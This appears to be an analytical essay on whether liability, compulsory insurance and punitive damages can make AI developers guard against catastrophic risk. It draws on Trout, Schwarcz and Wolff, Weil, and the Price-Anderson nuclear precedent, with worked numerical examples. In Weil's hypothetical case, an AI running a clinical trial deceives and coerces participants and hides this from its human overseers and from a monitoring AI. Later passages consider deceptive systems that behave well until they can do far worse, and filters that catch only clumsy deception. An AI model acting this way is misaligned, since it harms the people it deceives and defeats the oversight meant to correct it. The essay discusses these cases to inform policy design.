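If the premium falls by only half of what each precaution saves in expected harm, the developer will spend $18.3 million, the same as a developer with a *b* of 0.5 would spend under strict liability without insurance. If the premium reflects 30 per cent of the saving, the developer will spend $8.1 million, and at 20 per cent or less it will spend nothing. Full insurance therefore improves care only if the premium reflects a share of the saving larger than the developer's *b*. With a flat premium, even a developer that agrees with the regulator will spend nothing.

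In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security hoped that cyber insurers would spread good security as fire insurers had spread sprinklers. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, most cyber insurers instead set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. They assess security mainly through long questionnaires, and a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, because few insurers have the expertise to judge a model's safety.

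Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price the differences between developers' technologies, but argues that even crude premiums can discourage firms from doing too much of something dangerous. The example partly supports him. An insurer that can't observe precautions will expect none and charge everyone $100 million. That premium keeps the $50 million system off the market, but it also blocks a $90 million system that would be worth releasing with proper care.

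An insurer can also refuse to sell a policy until the developer takes certain precautions. If insurance is compulsory, the developer must then take them whatever its *b*. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff are more doubtful, since insurers often don't know which controls work best or whether customers keep them running. But an insurer wouldn't need a theory of AI safety to insist on basic precautions such as access controls. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 97 per cent of the companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application lacked access controls for their AI systems, though these were mostly ordinary businesses rather than developers.

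Evidence from other industries is mixed, but it may favour insurance against AI catastrophes. The studies Trout reviews suggest that insurance sometimes increases frequent, minor pollution but reduces catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. In another study he cites, American drivers who let an insurer monitor them became 30 per cent safer, but they had volunteered and were already safer than average.

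### Is the insurer's estimate any better?

Insurers usually estimate risk from past claims, and there are few claims for AI harms. Most AI incidents never become public, and Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the public ones are not a representative sample. Insurers may avoid recording the details of an incident, because plaintiffs could obtain the records and use them against the policyholder. Congress did not pass a law requiring critical infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents until 2022, after years of hoping insurers would collect the data.

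Even with two decades of experience, cyber insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response. Trout blames most of the unexpected losses on the pandemic, and notes that American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of premiums in 2017, despite two enormous attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya. That low payout shows that insurers can charge enough overall to stay in business, but they can do so without knowing which customers are careful.

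Competition between insurers can make the risk estimate worse. Suppose three insurers put the risk at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the regulator's figure, and each charges what it expects to pay out. The developer will buy from the first, because it is cheapest, and spend $18.3 million on precautions. That spending now depends on the insurer's optimism rather than the developer's. Trout argues that experienced insurers guard against this by charging extra when a risk is uncertain, but he also expects some to underprice AI cover at first to win customers and gather data. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, cyber insurers also keep inspections light because they fear losing customers.

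Claims soon show an insurer that it has underpriced ordinary accidents, but it may collect premiums for a rare catastrophe for decades before finding out that they were too low. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive foreseeable risks over one year with 99.5 per cent confidence. But if a specialist insurer had no other risks and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.2 per cent a year, it could meet this requirement without having the money to pay for one.

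Insurers aren't always the more cautious party, as their handling of terrorism shows. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers handle a danger fairly well once they have recognised it, even if they can't measure it, but do badly with dangers they haven't thought of. People have been discussing AI catastrophes for years, so insurers at least know to ask about them, though a catastrophe may still take a form they hadn't imagined.

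### Limits and exclusions

A premium reflects only the harm the policy covers. Suppose a system could do $100 billion of harm, with the same probabilities as before, and the developer owes nothing above the policy limit. The insurer agrees with the regulator and charges what it expects to pay.

| Policy limit | Spending on precautions ($m) | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0 | 10% |
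| $500 million | 18.3 | 4% |
| $2 billion | 46.1 | 1% |
| $20 billion | 92.1 | 0.1% |
| $100 billion | 124.3 | 0.02% |

Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. They would probably offer far less for AI catastrophes. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects a few to offer cover of a few hundred million dollars, with premiums of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, and the market to fail for cover well beyond $500 million.

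In 2025 Trout thought that a sudden $20 billion liability might bankrupt OpenAI and would probably bankrupt most smaller start-ups, but not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. For a company that could pay $20 billion itself, compulsory insurance would matter mainly because an insurer would make its own estimate of the risk.

Trout reports that as AI-related losses mount, more insurers are excluding them from their policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 assessment of generative AI by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body. Generative AI failed three of the nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and had difficulty meeting five more. The most basic failure was that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist.

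Some new specialist firms, by contrast, are offering AI insurance. In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout lists Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and his own employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. He says in his 2025 paper that AI insurance so far covers only small and medium accidents involving customers. He adds that standard policies almost certainly exclude critical infrastructure failures, nuclear harm and acts resembling war.

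If a law required insurance but allowed these exclusions, a developer could comply without paying anything for the risk of a catastrophe. If it forbade them and no insurer would sell cover, the requirement would amount to a ban. Weil accepts that a developer without cover or capital shouldn't be able to deploy, whereas Trout thinks that halting AI development because nobody sells the insurance would be a pyrrhic victory. A legislature that sets the amount of cover is also deciding how much risk to allow, which is the kind of judgment Weil hoped to avoid by relying on liability.

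Some harms are too large for any private insurer to cover. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory government scheme that would charge developers a fee based on a survey of experts, including the developers themselves. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards people for honest answers. That would discourage a developer from overstating or understating its concern. But a developer that sincerely underestimated the risk would still report a low estimate, and the other experts' answers would have to outweigh it.

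### What Trout would require

Trout concludes that insurance is most likely to reduce harm when the accident would be catastrophic and the victims would be strangers, since customers already press firms to avoid smaller failures. It also helps if liability is strict and clear, because insurers can otherwise save money by helping policyholders win lawsuits instead of preventing accidents. A single specialist insurer covering a few large policyholders helps too, because it can afford to study each of them and won't lose them to a rival that asks fewer questions.

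He would therefore require only the leading developers to insure, and only against named catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high credit rating, with no exclusions for the dangers that matter most. Since ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell this, he would encourage developers to form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government would make the insurance industry form a pool.

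A mutual would be good at spotting a careless member, because the others would have to pay for its accidents. But the members might all be optimistic. Suppose five developers have *b*s of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and their mutual prices the $1 billion risk at the average, 0.6 times the regulator's estimate. Each would then spend $22.0 million on precautions. Under strict liability, the most optimistic member would have spent nothing and the most careful $32.2 million. By the regulator's estimate, the mutual lowers the average cost per system from $64.8 million to $55.3 million. The mutual would help much less if all five had a *b* of 0.2. Trout hopes the required credit rating would keep members from pushing the price down, so the rating agency's view of AI risk matters too.

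### Nuclear power

The main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made American nuclear operators carry liability insurance and capped what they could owe. Utilities had largely refused to build reactors without affordable cover, and insurers had been unwilling to provide it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all 95 covered reactors owe up to $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to $15.5 billion. A surcharge could raise that to about $16.3 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond that.

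The private insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges higher premiums for plants it rates as riskier. Trout cites evidence that its ratings correlate with the safety findings of the federal regulator and of the industry's own inspectors.

A 1981 study compared insurers' estimate of the risk of a nuclear reactor accident with the government's. The insurers' premiums implied that a reactor core would suffer serious damage about once in 400 years of operation, which was 50 times the rate of once in 20,000 years estimated in a 1975 government study. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

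This is the best evidence for Weil's claim that an insurer would be more cautious, and here the insurer was also more cautious than the government. But the 1981 study came two years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so the premiums may have reflected it. Part of any premium covers overheads and profit, though that is unlikely to explain a fiftyfold difference.

The Three Mile Island accident happened even though the plant's operator had insurance. In 1975, Congress had also required nuclear operators to pay for one another's accidents, which should have given each an interest in the others' safety. But they would owe the money only after a disaster, and Trout notes that they didn't set up a mutual insurer or regulate themselves effectively until after the accident. They had treated the shared liability much as an optimistic developer treats damages. The mutual they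 created charges premiums in advance and accepts only operators that belong to the industry's inspection body.

Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI, so developers or their insurers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Trout defends a cap on liability as long as it is well above what the developer could pay by itself, because unlimited cover would be too expensive or impossible to buy. He suggests that raising the cap above a figure such as $200 billion wouldn't make developers much more careful. That may be true, but the nuclear cap is less than a tenth of that amount, even though the operators of 95 reactors share the cost.

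### Punitive damages for a near miss

Insurance doesn't solve the problem of a catastrophe whose damages exceed any policy. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains Weil's reasoning that once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, the developer pays nothing more for any further harm. Weil would therefore make the developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller harm occurs.

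He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes 100 participants seriously ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

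The $2 billion award makes the developer count the whole risk only if a near miss is certain to happen and lead to a successful lawsuit. If the regulator puts the chance of that at 10 per cent, the developer should expect to pay only $200 million in punitive damages. The award would have to be $20 billion for the developer to count the full $2 billion.

A developer that is sure its system behaves well will discount even punitive damages. Weil himself says that the people who deployed his imaginary system "probably thought it was not so misaligned". Suppose a developer has $20 billion and its estimates of the chances of a near miss and a catastrophe are each a tenth of the regulator's. Without punitive damages, it expects to lose about $4 million from a catastrophe, since it puts the chance at 0.02 per cent and can lose only what it has. If a near miss would bring a $20 billion award, it expects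 to pay another $200 million, since it puts the chance of a near miss at 1 per cent. The award raises its expected liability about fiftyfold because the developer can still pay after a near miss. But $200 million is only a tenth of what the regulator wants it to take into account.

The proposal works better if the developer is optimistic mainly about catastrophes. Suppose it has seen enough ordinary failures to put the chance of a near miss at 8 per cent, but thinks a catastrophe is a hundred times less likely than the regulator does. It now expects to pay $1.6 billion in punitive damages. It would expect this even if it dismissed the risk of catastrophe entirely, as long as it thought a jury would take that risk seriously. Punitive damages can therefore correct for a developer's optimism about catastrophes, but they do much less if it doesn't expect near misses either.

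Compulsory insurance could in principle help with that second developer, because an insurer would estimate the chance of a near miss too. But some American states, including California and New York, don't let insurers cover punitive damages, so a legislature would have to change the rule there first.

### Asking a jury to price a catastrophe

The award depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the jury in Weil's example put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 per cent, the $2 billion would become $200 million, and at 2 per cent it would become $20 billion. After eight weeks of discussion, the estimates of the worried and sceptical participants in the 2023 forecasting study still differed by a factor of more than 100. If each side in a lawsuit called experts from a different group, the jury could justify any award within a similarly wide range.

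Weil admits that this is a formidable problem and has encouraged safety researchers to develop better ways of estimating such risks. But he replies that any policy for reducing AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly. A jury would also know more than a regulator did before release, because it would know how a particular system had failed. This is a good answer to people who prefer safety rules because they think these avoid guesswork. It helps less with deterrence, since the developer must guess the award before the failure happens, and a developer that thinks the idea of a catastrophe is absurd may expect the jury to agree.

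Existing law is a more immediate obstacle, because courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and a developer who sincerely believes the risk is low may have shown neither. Weil would extend punitive damages to ordinary negligence and strict liability. He argues that state courts could do this themselves, and that requiring malice makes little sense if the purpose is to make up for other damages that deter too little.

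The $2 billion is also 200 times the participants' actual losses. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. Nine times the compensation here would be $90 million. Weil notes that some precedents allow more. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), for example, the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages where the actual loss was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. That reasoning fits a near miss, although TXO had acted in bad faith. State courts and legislatures can drop the requirement of malice, but they can't lift the constitutional limits set by the Supreme Court.

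In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) prefers legislation because courts may take too long to establish the new rules and developers respond to the liability they expect. He suggests announcing strict liability and punitive damages before the first case arises. He would also consider paying part of the awards into an AI safety fund, so that the legislature would not have to explain why 100 people should receive $20 million each.

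### Catastrophes without a warning, and warnings without a catastrophe

Some catastrophes may have no near miss beforehand. An AI system that deceives people might behave well until it can do something much worse than corrupt a clinical trial. If the chance of a near miss in the example were 0.1 per cent instead of 10 per cent, the award would have to be $2 trillion, which is again more than any developer could pay.

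Weil accepts this objection. In an online reply, he wrote that his framework wouldn't work very well if the key decision-makers expect near misses to be rare. The framework depends on what they expect, so it can fail even when near misses are common. He says he sees no strong reason to think near misses are unlikely, but an optimistic developer may disagree.

Punitive damages could also encourage a developer to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. A reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal on the forum LessWrong, asked whether relying on tort law would discourage only the "small" incidents. Suppose the developer and the regulator agree that the chance of a near miss is 10 per cent and the chance of a catastrophe is 0.2 per cent. The developer can spend $20 million on a filter that halves the chance of a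 near miss by blocking clumsy deception but not skilful deception. It can also spend $80 million on research that halves the chance of a catastrophe but not of a near miss. The jury sets punitive damages as in Weil's example, so the research would halve the award. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| What the developer buys | Cost | Expected punitive damages | Total for the developer | Expected harm from a catastrophe |
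|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Filter | 20 | 100 | 120 | 2,000 |
| Research | 80 | 100 | 180 | 1,000 |
| Both | 100 | 50 | 150 | 1,000 |

The developer buys only the filter. The research would have been worth its price without the filter, because it would have saved $100 million in expected damages. With the filter in place, the research saves only $50 million, so the developer doesn't buy it and the public still faces $2 billion of expected harm.

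Weil recognises that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms might do less to prevent large ones, but says there is no strong reason to expect this. It seems a real danger with systems that may conceal what they are doing, because a developer can remove the failures it sees without knowing whether it has removed their cause. Liability also tends to discourage developers from looking for dangers, which Ramakrishnan calls "actively perverse", and this would make the problem worse.

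In theory, a jury could correct the incentive by dividing the $2 billion by the chance of a near miss. The award would be $20 billion without the filter and $40 billion with it, so the filter would no longer save the developer anything, and the research would save it $1 billion. But the jury would have to estimate how likely both the near miss and the catastrophe were, and a developer with the filter would need $40 billion to pay the award.
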